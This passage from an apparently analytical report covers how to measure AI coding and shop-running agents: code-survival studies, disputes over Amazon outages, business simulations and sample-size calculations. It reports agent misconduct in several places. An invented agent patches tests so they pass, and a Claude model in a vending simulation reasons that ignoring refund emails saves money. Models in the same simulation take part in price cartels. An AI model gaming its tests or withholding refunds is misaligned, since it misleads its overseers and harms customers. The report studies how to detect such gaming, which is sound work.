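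Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to compare agent-written and human-written code more directly. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out the method and hypotheses before there are any results, so the claim in its title is still a prediction. They will take problems that human developers fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and have agents built on three language models solve the same problem. They will then compare how quickly complexity, duplication and other signs of debt grow across releases.

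Giving agents and humans the same task removes the confounder that undermined the first section's comparison between the agent and the engineers. But each agent starts from code that humans wrote, so it never has to build on its own earlier shortcuts, which is where debt should do the most harm. The original fixes have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The study will measure the code with analysis tools, so it won't show how many hours of work the debt adds.

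### Whether people change agent code sooner

Another group of studies follows code after a project accepts it. Developers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the main code. Here, "contribution" means an accepted pull request. Most of these studies measure the time until someone first changes or deletes a line, so a hazard ratio above 1 means that agent-written lines are changed or deleted sooner than human-written ones.

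Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agent lines with human lines in the same project and found a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which shows no clear difference in how soon people change the two kinds of code. But the projects varied enormously, so the average describes few of them well.

The reasons for the changes did differ. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Using two models of the same data, Xia and Miller report increases of 46% and 49% in corrective work, which includes security fixes and reversals as well as bug fixes.

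The models differ in how they treat a line that someone has already changed for another reason. For example, developers might rewrite 500 of 1,000 lines in the first month to add features, and bug fixes might change 20 of the other 500 in the second month. A Cox model, which produced the 49%, drops the rewritten lines and calculates a rate of 20 in 500, or 4%. A Fine–Gray model, which produced the 46%, keeps them and calculates 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The Cox rate describes the risk to a line that is still unchanged, while the Fine–Gray rate is tied to the share of all lines that a fix eventually reaches. The 49% and 46% estimates are close, but both are imprecise. The interval for the Cox hazard ratio of 1.49 runs from 1.05 to 2.12, and the interval for the Fine–Gray ratio of 1.46 from 1.02 to 2.08.

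Xia and Miller also looked for the burden across whole projects. When the share of agent-written code was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The same held for commits by human developers alone. Technical debt would produce this pattern, but the controls they describe do not include the calendar date. Agent use grew quickly during that year, so anything else that raised the number of fixes over the same months could explain part of the link.

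Review may also affect how soon people change agent code. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project accepted without review, people changed its agent code about 6% faster relative to its human code. But projects that skip review may differ in many other ways, and the lower end of the estimate's interval is close to no effect.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a more favourable result for agents. The study followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 contributions to 215 projects, each line for at least five months. When every contribution counted equally, people changed agent lines later than human lines in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). Counting every line equally instead gave a ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is consistent with no difference.

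It is legitimate to weight every contribution equally, which describes a typical piece of work, or to weight every line equally, which describes a typical line. Most lines may come from a few very large contributions.

The difference also took time to appear. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. The analytics company GitClear had based its concern that AI-assisted code is disposable on the number of lines developers revise within two weeks. Rahman and colleagues found almost no difference in that window.

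Timing could also explain some of the later gap. Projects accepted most of the supervised agents' work in June and July 2025, more than two months after the typical human contribution in the data. Comparing these agents with humans only within the same project and month raised the ratio from 0.76 to 0.96, although few months had enough of both for a precise estimate.

Other teams got different results, which the same three researchers summarise in a November 2026 re-analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits from each of five agents, though the effects were small. Kraishan measured changes over 90 days and found that code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor changed less than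 human code, while code from Codex and Devin changed about as much. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes within 30 days, and found that agent contributions had 1.62 times the odds of needing one.

### One dataset, 88 analyses

These teams studied different projects with different methods, so their disagreement could come from either. To separate the two, Rahman and colleagues went back to the data from their first study and varied the method. They identified nine choices that every such study has to make:

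- how to follow a line when the code around it moves;
- which files to leave out;
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or whole contributions;
- what counts as a change;
- how to infer the reason for a change;
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them;
- how to compute the uncertainty;
- how long to keep watching;
- how to identify who made the change.

The researchers combined the choices that affect the hazard ratio into 88 analyses, called specifications. Half cover Devin, which its maker presents as an autonomous software engineer, and half cover four agents that developers supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The researchers then recalculated the verdicts using different observation windows and ways of computing uncertainty, and separately examined the reasons for changes and who made them.

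Some of the choices have a clear right answer. Several earlier studies tracked each line by its position in the file, so inserting a line above it could look like a change. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself. Bundled and generated files also distort the results because tools rewrite them in bulk. Human contributions accounted for 96% of the lines in such files, and most of those lines came from a single file. Including these files raised the share of human lines that had changed from 25% to 46.5% and made agent code look far more durable than it was.

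Other choices, such as whether to give equal weight to lines, contributions or blocks of lines, have no right answer. Across all projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally, 1.19 when each contribution did, and 1.56 when each block of lines did. One contribution to a PDF library, pdfme, explains most of the spread. It added 36,537 lines, almost 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and people changed only 4.8% of them. Without it, the ratio per line rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

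When the researchers kept only contributions with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's ratio rose to 1.70. It rose because the stricter rule removed most of Devin's lines, including the large pdfme contribution. Longer observation doesn't explain the increase, since the ratio was 1.72 when the same contributions were followed for only five months.

For Devin, though, the verdict depended most on how the researchers computed uncertainty. A significance test has to assume that some units are independent, and lines of code are not. One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines of Devin's code. A test that treats lines as independent counts that commit as 128 pieces of evidence, although it reflects one decision. The table gives the verdicts of the 22 specifications that compare Devin's code with human code across all projects.

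| What the test treats as independent | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line, block or weighted line | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Each contribution | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Each project | 3 | 18 | 1 |

Treating projects as independent is the most defensible option, because developers in the same project share habits and tools, and a single commit can change code from many of the project's contributions. This choice makes the standard error for the main comparison of lines almost 50 times larger. A later section shows how much such clustering changes the amount of data a test needs.

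The researchers also shuffled the agent and human labels at random 500 times and repeated the analyses. When they treated projects as the independent unit, 35% of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" verdicts, so chance could easily have produced the three in the real data. The 15 verdicts in the first row are also weaker evidence than they appear, since about 9% of the shuffles produced as many.

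When the researchers compared Devin's code only with human code in the same project, none of the 22 specifications showed a clear difference. The two kinds of code may still differ in how long they last. Only 31 projects contained both, too few for the main comparison to reliably detect a difference unless people changed Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate of human code.

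The result for the supervised agents is steadier. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 specifications, more than the shuffled labels would explain, and 42 of the 44 estimates pointed in that direction. Copilot accounts for most of this. It was the only agent whose own interval excluded the possibility of no difference in within-project comparisons.

Rahman and colleagues also approximated the earlier studies' methods on their own data, and partly reproduced Popescu and colleagues' result. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 88.6% for Devin and 81.8% for Claude Code. But the shares for Codex and Copilot were higher than for humans, at 93.2% and 96.1%. Within projects, only Copilot's code still differed from human code, and it lasted longer. Popescu and colleagues' finding that human code outlasts every agent's is therefore weak evidence about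 agents in general, especially over a period as short as three weeks.

### Whether agent code needs more repairs

The extra corrective work that Xia and Miller found would be stronger evidence of debt than a difference in overall change rates, but the finding depends on how commits are sorted by purpose. The re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues suggests that the sorting method can determine the result. Agent code received fewer fixes than human code when commits were labeled mainly by keywords (hazard ratio 0.68), but more when language models labeled them (hazard ratio 1.37). Neither result was statistically significant.

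The keyword rules made obvious mistakes, such as labelling the restyling commit in lingo.dev a bug fix because its message began with "fix". Their labels matched human labels only modestly, while the language models' labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other. Xia and Miller used better rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a human reader's on a sample of 100 commits.

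With the more reliable labels, the re-analysis gives 1.37, in the same direction as Xia and Miller's 1.49, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found more fixes after agent contributions. However, after Rahman and colleagues corrected the language models' labels for known errors, bug fixes made up about a quarter of the commits that changed each group's code. The evidence leans towards more repairs for agent code, but one significant result with an interval that starts at 1.05 isn't conclusive.

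In the re-analysis, human developers made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent code, counting changes of every kind over the whole period. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that contributed the code also made almost 70% of the fixes to it, but they counted only verified fixes within a month. Agents therefore probably do more of the early repairs, while people do more of the later upkeep.

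### Why unchanged code is ambiguous

A line of code may go unchanged because it is good or because nobody has looked at it. The retry in the payment service stayed unchanged from March to November, so a study that ended in October would have counted it as surviving code, with nothing to distinguish it from good code.

Rahman and colleagues tried to test for this problem in their first study. They reasoned that if agent code survived only because its defects surface later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, and the researchers saw no sign of hidden defects. But the test counts only defects that someone fixed before the study ended. The contributions had been in place for a year at most, while the vulnerabilities in the previous section typically lasted almost three years. The shares also came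 from the kind of keyword labels that proved unreliable in the later re-analysis.

Their attempt to predict changes gives another reason for caution. A model that used the contents of files had a 70% chance of ranking a file that people later changed above one that they left alone. A simpler model, which used only a file's size and how often people had changed it in the previous three months, had a 78% chance. So whether code survives depends heavily on how busy that part of the project is. If agents work more often in parts that people rarely change, their code will last longer than other code of the same quality.

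Technical debt may even make code less likely to change, because developers who find a file confusing may add new code around it instead of editing it. Each workaround adds to the debt, but the original lines survive and raise the measured survival rate.

Changed code is just as hard to interpret. Almost 19% of changes to a line's content altered only the spacing. Some of the others continued the original work. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days, and in a sample of 20 such commits, 14 belonged to the same task or to a series of similar ones. Developers also extend code because it is useful, so a successful feature may change more often than a useless one.

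More than 95% of the 36,537 lines in Devin's pdfme contribution stayed as Devin wrote them. That alone doesn't establish that the work is solid, because the lines would also have survived if nobody had needed to open them. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to know whether anyone had tried to build on those lines and how long it took them.

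## Why a result is hard to trace to one piece of work

A company can count refunds more easily than the half hours it loses to technical debt, but it still has to find out whose work caused the refunds. In the payment service, the retry, the hundreds of other changes and the November sale all affect the same outcome signal.

### The parts of an outcome

An outcome is roughly a sum of three parts:

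Y = w + o + s

Y is the measured outcome, w is the effect of the piece of work in question, o is the effect of everyone else's work, and s is the effect of outside shocks, such as a busy season or a fault at a bank. Suppose complaints about payments rise by 370 in November. The retry may have added 150 and the sale 300, while another team's clearer receipts removed 80. The company would see the same rise if the retry had added 20, the sale had added 350, and the receipts had made no difference.

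A company that wants to judge two agents, A and B, can average over many pieces of work:

Y_A − Y_B = (w_A − w_B) + (o_A − o_B) + (s_A − s_B)

Each letter now stands for an average, and the company wants to estimate the first bracket. If other work and outside shocks affect both agents alike, the remaining brackets contain only random noise and shrink as the number of tasks grows. If one agent regularly works under worse conditions, they contain confounding that more data won't remove.

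### Changes released together

If a company releases 50 changes on the same night and complaints rise, it has one outcome for 50 pieces of work. When engineers can reproduce the failure, they can remove half the changes, test again and keep halving, which finds a single faulty change among 50 in at most six rounds. They can't do this when the outcome is customers leaving, because nobody can rerun the month without some of the changes.

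Results are hard to trace to one piece of work in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026), an experiment in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius runs a small shop that sells real goods. In the first phase, the shop lost money and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder. In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

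By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and given the agent customer-management software and a way to collect payment before ordering. It had also added a second agent as a manager that could set sales targets. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases aren't cleanly separated, and its profit chart combines all the locations. The improvement seems real, but nobody can infer from it whether another shopkeeper should pay for the newer model or for the manager. Running the old model with the new tools would help separate their effects.

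### Failures that need several causes

The sum above is valid only if effects add up, and in many failures they don't. The retry did almost no harm in ordinary traffic, and without it the sale would have produced late confirmations but no double charges. If the refunds cost $60,000, removing either the retry or the sale would have saved the whole $60,000. A company that attributes to each cause the amount its removal would have saved therefore arrives at a total of $120,000.

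Microsoft's November outage also required both an old defect and a change in load. An engineer deciding what to repair will probably name the defect, while a manager asking why it happened that day will name the change in load. Both answers are correct, so a company can choose the more convenient one.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about how much AI had contributed to failures on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) counted four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices. A Fortune (2026) article from the day before reported that more than 22,000 users had logged problems with the site on an outage tracker that month.

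The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, and listed new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards as a contributing factor. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, adds that an internal document traced the pattern to the third quarter and that someone later deleted the reference to AI.

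Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error and said its systems had allowed the error to do more damage than it should have. It also said the incidents were unrelated.

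The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The note covered several months and any change made with AI's help, while Amazon's reply covered about a week of incidents and emphasised AI-written code. A change based on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if an engineer types all of it. The incident also had at least four causes, and "user error" describes only one of them, the engineer's trust in the tool. The others were the old wiki page, the tool's inference and the weak safeguards.

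Even an agreed count of incidents would be weak evidence of whether AI tools add risk. If Amazon's one incident was among the four that Fortune counted, the share involving AI was one in four, and a 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from under 1% to 81%. The interpretation also depends on what share of all changes engineers make with AI. If it is 25%, one incident in four is the expected rate if the tools add no risk. If it is 5%, the same count would mean that AI-assisted changes fail more than six times as often as other changes. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stands by its claim to have seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but has released no data that would let outsiders check.

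An earlier dispute concerned a December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs with each. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

### Traffic and season

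Shops sell more in some months than in others. *Case Studies in Advertising* describes how firms schedule campaigns for their peak seasons and best markets, so that comparing sales before and after a campaign overstates its effect by including purchases that the season would have brought anyway. If an agent takes over a shop's prices in November, the same comparison will overstate the agent's effect too.

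In software, heavy traffic has the opposite effect, because it exposes defects. Counting failures per million payments instead of per month corrects for this when a fault affects a fixed share of payments. But the retry hardly ever fires until confirmations start to queue, and then it fires thousands of times. Its failure rate rises much faster than traffic does, so even after this correction the March change looks harmless until November.

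Companies also adjust their releases to the time of year. Many stop risky releases before a big sale, so the changes they do release then are unusually safe but face unusually heavy use. Comparing a month with the same month of the previous year removes only the effects that repeat each year.

### Who gets the hard tasks

The first section's comparison between the agent and the engineers was flawed because managers gave them different work. Differences in assigned work can also hide an agent's gaming of its tests. In this invented example, the gaming agent patches tests until they pass, the honest agent repairs the underlying faults, and each completes 1,000 tasks.

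| | Gaming agent | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks that cause an incident | 27 of 900 (3%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Hard tasks that cause an incident | 20 of 100 (20%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All tasks, as assigned | 47 of 1,000 (4.7%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) |
| All tasks, if half were easy and half hard | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The gaming agent causes incidents at two to three times the other agent's rate on both easy and hard tasks. But 90% of its tasks were easy, so it has fewer incidents overall, and a company that chose between the agents on that basis would keep the wrong one.

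Comparing tasks of similar difficulty solves this only if someone recorded the difficulty before the work began. Companies often judge difficulty afterwards, by hours spent or lines changed, and both depend on how the agent worked. Repairing the race condition might take two days, while adding the retry takes ten minutes, so the same task would be rated harder for the honest agent than for the gaming one.

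An agent that games its tests will also have more incidents than its methods alone would cause if its perfect results persuade managers to give it the hardest tasks. The managers may then blame all of the incidents on the difficulty of the work, including those its methods caused.

### Repairs by other people

If an engineer had noticed the retry in June and replaced it with a unique purchase key, no customer would have paid twice in November. The agent's work would have been just as bad, but its record would not have shown a problem. In the equation, the engineer's work cancels the agent's, and the only sign of harm is the few hours the engineer spent on the fix.

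People probably do most of the maintenance of agent-written code, and they probably don't choose what to check and repair at random. If engineers give the closest review to the agent they trust least, its worst changes may never reach a customer, and it could have fewer incidents than an agent that nobody checked.

### Effects on other teams and firms

Work can also cause harm that appears in another team's results. Each retry sends an extra request to the card processor. If those requests slow down another team's refund service, the delay counts against that team.

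*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how a language model running a company affects that company and its rivals. In a simulated market, eight companies, each run by a different model, compete for the same customers for 500 days. The researchers replaced one model at a time with a fixed set of business rules, kept the other seven in place and ran the market again. They measured the model's effects as the difference between the two runs, and did this under three sets of economic conditions.

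GPT-5.6 Sol's company finished about $132,000 better off on average than the rule-based company in the same position, but its seven rivals together finished about $221,000 worse off. With GPT-6 Astra, the company finished about $116,000 better off and its rivals together about $350,000 better off. Someone who looked only at each company's own result would prefer Sol, even though the eight companies together finished worse off with Sol and better off with Astra.

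The effect of one model on another particular model was much harder to establish. Yan and colleagues looked at 56 such pairs and called an effect relatively stable if its average over five observations was larger than its standard deviation. Four pairs passed, which is no more than chance would produce. If there were no real effects and the observations were independent and normally distributed, about 9% of pairs, or five of the 56, would pass. The researchers treat their explanations for the four as hypotheses.

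Sometimes a measure leaves out the people harmed. In Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which models run competing vending machines, the score is the money left at the end. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs and, in one run, reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money. A real shop might lose those customers later, but the simulation had no clear penalty for withholding refunds.

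Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this earlier Claude model took part in price cartels less often than its predecessors and also performed worse. This does not show that decent conduct hurt its performance, because successive models differ in many ways besides their honesty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the Arena runs and still won.

### How much customers' spending varies

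The effect of one piece of work on revenue is usually tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what people buy. Some of the best evidence comes from advertising, where firms can choose at random who sees an advert. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 such experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the adverts.

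An earlier working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), describes the design in detail. Nineteen experiments tracked individual customers' purchases, both online and in stores, and six counted new accounts at financial firms. The median campaign lasted 14 days and reached more than a million people. Few companies will ever have data this good on an agent's work.

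In the median campaign, the standard deviation of sales per person was almost ten times the mean. Most people buy nothing in a given fortnight, and a few spend hundreds of dollars. Lewis and Rao illustrate the consequence with a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, and half of each sale is gross profit. To earn a 25% return on its cost, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. With two groups of equal size, the share of all variation in sales that comes from the campaign is

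R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054

A very successful campaign explains about five millionths of the differences between customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm with an estimated return of 25% therefore could not rule out a 25% loss or a 75% gain. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

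Firms that don't randomise can become much more confident in a much less accurate answer. Lewis and Rao cite the president of the data company comScore, who compared people who had and hadn't seen adverts and reported a 300% improvement. Advertisers target people who are already likely to buy, and Lewis and Rao calculate that even modest targeting can create a difference between the groups 600 times as large as the effect an advert needs to break even. In their example, an advert costs half a cent per viewer and a sale earns $30, so the advert breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy.

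The figure of 600 follows only if targeted people are ten percentage points more likely to buy, which is not a modest difference. If their chance of buying is 5.5% instead of 5%, the difference is still 30 times the real effect, more than enough to ruin the comparison.

Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They argue that when returns are this hard to measure, firms face little pressure to correct a wasteful budget. Agents whose work slightly lowers revenue may also go uncorrected. An agent that breaks the checkout page is easy to catch because its effect is much larger. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

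### When the same agent runs the same shop

Simulations let researchers hold the customers fixed and see how much an agent's results vary. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each of 18 models started with ¥100,000 and ran online shops for a simulated year, five times over. Fixed rules governed how customers bought and how suppliers bargained, and every run had the same calendar of promotions and disasters.

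The results still varied widely. Qwen3.7-Max finished one year with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. It earned more on average than the older Qwen3.6-Plus, but less in its worst year than Qwen3.6-Plus did in any year. Ten of the 90 runs, spread over four models, ended in bankruptcy.

The same agent can get different results in the same market because language models choose their words partly at random, and a different order in January can lead to a different business by June. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent and not from chance. In the simulated market, chance affected only the wording of suppliers' messages, but the agent's own choices were also partly random. A company that tries an agent for one year sees only one of its possible results, which also depends on variation in the real market.

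A model can also earn a high total while making bad decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, with an average of about ¥1.43 million, yet ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. When a supplier sent a bad batch, the agents' balance fell, but they got no message identifying the supplier. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudsters had a standard deviation larger than its mean over the five runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how careful a model is with suppliers.

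Reporting a model's best run instead of its average favours erratic models. The best of five normally distributed results is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a model gains more when its results vary more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored by its average over five runs. *RetailBench (2026)*, a supermarket simulation, reports each model's best run, the one in which the business survived longest. GPT-5.5 has the highest net worth among these best runs, but in E-Commerce Bench, a different benchmark, two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17.

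Averages over many runs are steadier than single runs. In CEO Arena, which has the most recent models, the models sometimes changed places in individual runs under the same economic conditions, but the average over three repeats gave the same full ranking as the main evaluation. Astra and Sol made money on average in every repeat, while third-place Qwen 3.8 Max made money on average in some repeats and lost it in others.

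### What random assignment fixes

If a company assigns each task to an agent by coin toss, hard tasks, busy weeks and careful reviewers will be spread evenly between the agents on average. So will confounders nobody has thought of, and the last two brackets of the comparison will therefore tend towards zero. With an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the gaming agent in the table would cause incidents on about 11.5% of its tasks and the honest agent on about 5.5%.

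The coin toss gives the company an average over many tasks, but it doesn't show whether the retry caused one particular refund. It also doesn't reduce the variation in customers' spending, which made the intervals so wide even in Lewis and Rao's randomised experiments. The next section covers how many tasks or customers a company would need.

Random assignment doesn't prevent spillovers either. Suppose an agent manages prices for a randomly chosen half of a shop's products, and each half normally sells 100 units a day. The agent cuts its prices, and customers switch 10 of their daily purchases from the other half to the agent's. The agent's half now sells 110 units a day and the other half sells 90, an apparent gain of 20. If the agent managed every product, and lower prices brought in no new customers, the gain would be zero.

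People can also undo the benefits of randomisation by choosing what to put into the experiment. METR found in an earlier experiment that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In February, METR (2026) described its attempt to repeat the study with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each one.

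The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI in the later one, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect.

The main reason is that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

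Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, a perfectly randomised experiment will find a saving of 5%, which is correct for those tasks but understates the saving across all 100.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the slowest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it was. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. Some said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI.

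METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, an outside re-analysis, estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers considered. It uses assumptions that favour high speedups in order to see how much selection could matter, so the 25% figure is not a best guess.

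METR is considering other designs. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less likely to detect a real difference. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Selection is less of a problem for a company comparing two agents, because agents rarely turn down work. But managers may still exclude the riskiest changes from random assignment, where a gamed test could do the most damage.

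## How many outcomes it takes to expose a gamed proxy

Suppose a company assigns every task, including the risky ones, to one of two agents by coin toss. Hard tasks and busy weeks then even out between the agents on average, but luck still affects every outcome. How much data the company needs to compare the agents depends mostly on how much their true performance differs and how much outcomes vary from task to task.

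### The sample-size formula

Let each agent complete n tasks. The standard deviation of the outcomes is s, and the true difference between the two averages is d. Luck scatters the measured difference around d with a standard error of

SE = s × √(2/n)

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. They also usually want 80% power. About 80% of measured differences lie above d − 0.84 SE, so the test has 80% power when that point sits exactly at 1.96 SE, which means that d = 2.8 SE. Solving for n gives

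n = 2 × 2.8² × s²/d² = 15.68 × s²/d²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the same formula and calls it the "Rule of 16". The name comes from Lehr's 1992 paper *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, which rounded 15.68 up to 16 and urged statisticians to memorise the formula for meetings without a computer. The 16 becomes 21 for 90% power, or 23.5 for a 1% risk of a false alarm.

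When each outcome is either a failure or not, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two groups' failure rates. For counts of independent events, such as monthly complaints, s² is about equal to the average count. In the first section, a retry added ten complaints a month to the usual 40, so the average of the two groups is 45. The formula gives 15.68 × 45/10², so the company would need about seven months with the retry and seven without it, with nothing else changing during that time.

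### An agent that games some of its tasks

Suppose honest work fails 5% of the time and gamed work fails 15% of the time. If one agent games every task and the other games none, 141 tasks per group are enough. But an agent may well game only the tasks it can't pass honestly. If those are 10% of its tasks, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

The honest tasks have diluted a difference of ten percentage points to one. The average rate is now 5.5%, so

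n = 15.68 × 0.055 × 0.945 / 0.01² ≈ 8,150 tasks per group

If the company completes 100 week-long tasks a week, half with each agent, the 16,300 tasks will take about three years. By then it will probably have replaced both agents several times. If the agent games only 1% of its tasks, its failure rate is 5.1%, and the company would need about 752,000 tasks per group.

A company that stops after ten weeks has 500 tasks per group and about a 10% chance of a significant result. With so few tasks, the measured difference has to exceed 2.8 percentage points to be significant, so any significant result overstates the true difference of one point almost threefold. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) warns of the same problem in product experiments, where chronically low power leads firms to overvalue the changes that appear to win.

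### Failures that come too late

These figures count every failure, however late. If only a fifth of failures occur within the observation window, for both honest and gamed work, the company sees failure rates of 1% and 1.2% and needs about 42,600 tasks per group, about five times as many. Shortening the window makes each result arrive sooner but raises the number of results the company needs.

Failures of gamed work probably take longer to appear than failures of honest work, because a gamed fix like the retry can turn a frequent failure into a rare one. Suppose a fifth of the failures of honest work appear inside the window, but only a twentieth of the failures of gamed work do. The visible failure rates are then 1% for honest work and 0.75% for gamed work, so gaming appears to reduce failures. Measuring more tasks would make the company more confident in this wrong conclusion. Because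 gamed work in this example has three times as many failures in total, the ranking reverses whenever its failures are less than a third as likely as those of honest work to appear inside the window.

### Tasks that share a repository

The formula also assumes that each task provides independent evidence. Tasks in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) share tests, reviewers and traffic, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each repository contains m tasks from one agent, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tasks grows by a factor called the design effect:

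1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 tasks per repository and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The main example then requires about 28,100 tasks per group, spread over more than 560 repositories.

Adding tasks to the same few repositories helps less and less. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks in one repository provides no more information than 20 independent tasks. The company therefore needs more than 400 repositories per agent, no matter how many tasks it runs in each.

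The table assumes 100 tasks a week across both groups and leaves out the wait for the last outcomes.

| Situation | Failure rates compared | Tasks per group | Time to complete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task gamed | 5% and 15% | 141 | 3 weeks |
| 10% of tasks gamed | 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 3 years |
| 10% gamed, 50 tasks per repository | 5% and 6% | 28,100 | 11 years |
| 10% gamed, a fifth of failures seen | 1% and 1.2% | 42,600 | 16 years |
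| 1% of tasks gamed | 5% and 5.1% | 752,000 | almost 290 years |

Clustering can have a far larger effect with lines of code. When Rahman and colleagues grouped Devin's lines by repository, the standard error grew almost 50-fold. Because information falls with the square of the standard error, roughly 2,000 of those lines provided as much information as one independent line. For the agents that developers supervise, the researchers had 128 repositories containing both agent and human code. With that sample, they could reliably detect a difference only if people changed agent code at least 58% faster than human code, or at least 37% slower.

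A company can avoid most of this problem by having both agents work in every repository and randomly assigning each task to one of them. Whatever makes a repository risky then affects both agents' results and largely cancels out in the comparison. But one agent's bad code can cause failures in the other agent's later work, which also makes the two look more alike.

### Revenue and retention

For revenue it is easier to express both quantities relative to average sales. Lehr gives a version of the formula for this:

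n = 16 × (standard deviation as a share of the mean)² / (effect as a share of the mean)²

In Lewis and Rao's advertising experiments, the standard deviation of customers' spending was typically about ten times the mean. Detecting a 1% change in revenue therefore takes 16 × 10²/0.01², or 16 million customers per group. Letting each customer's purchases accumulate over several weeks doesn't remove the need for a large sample, and Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

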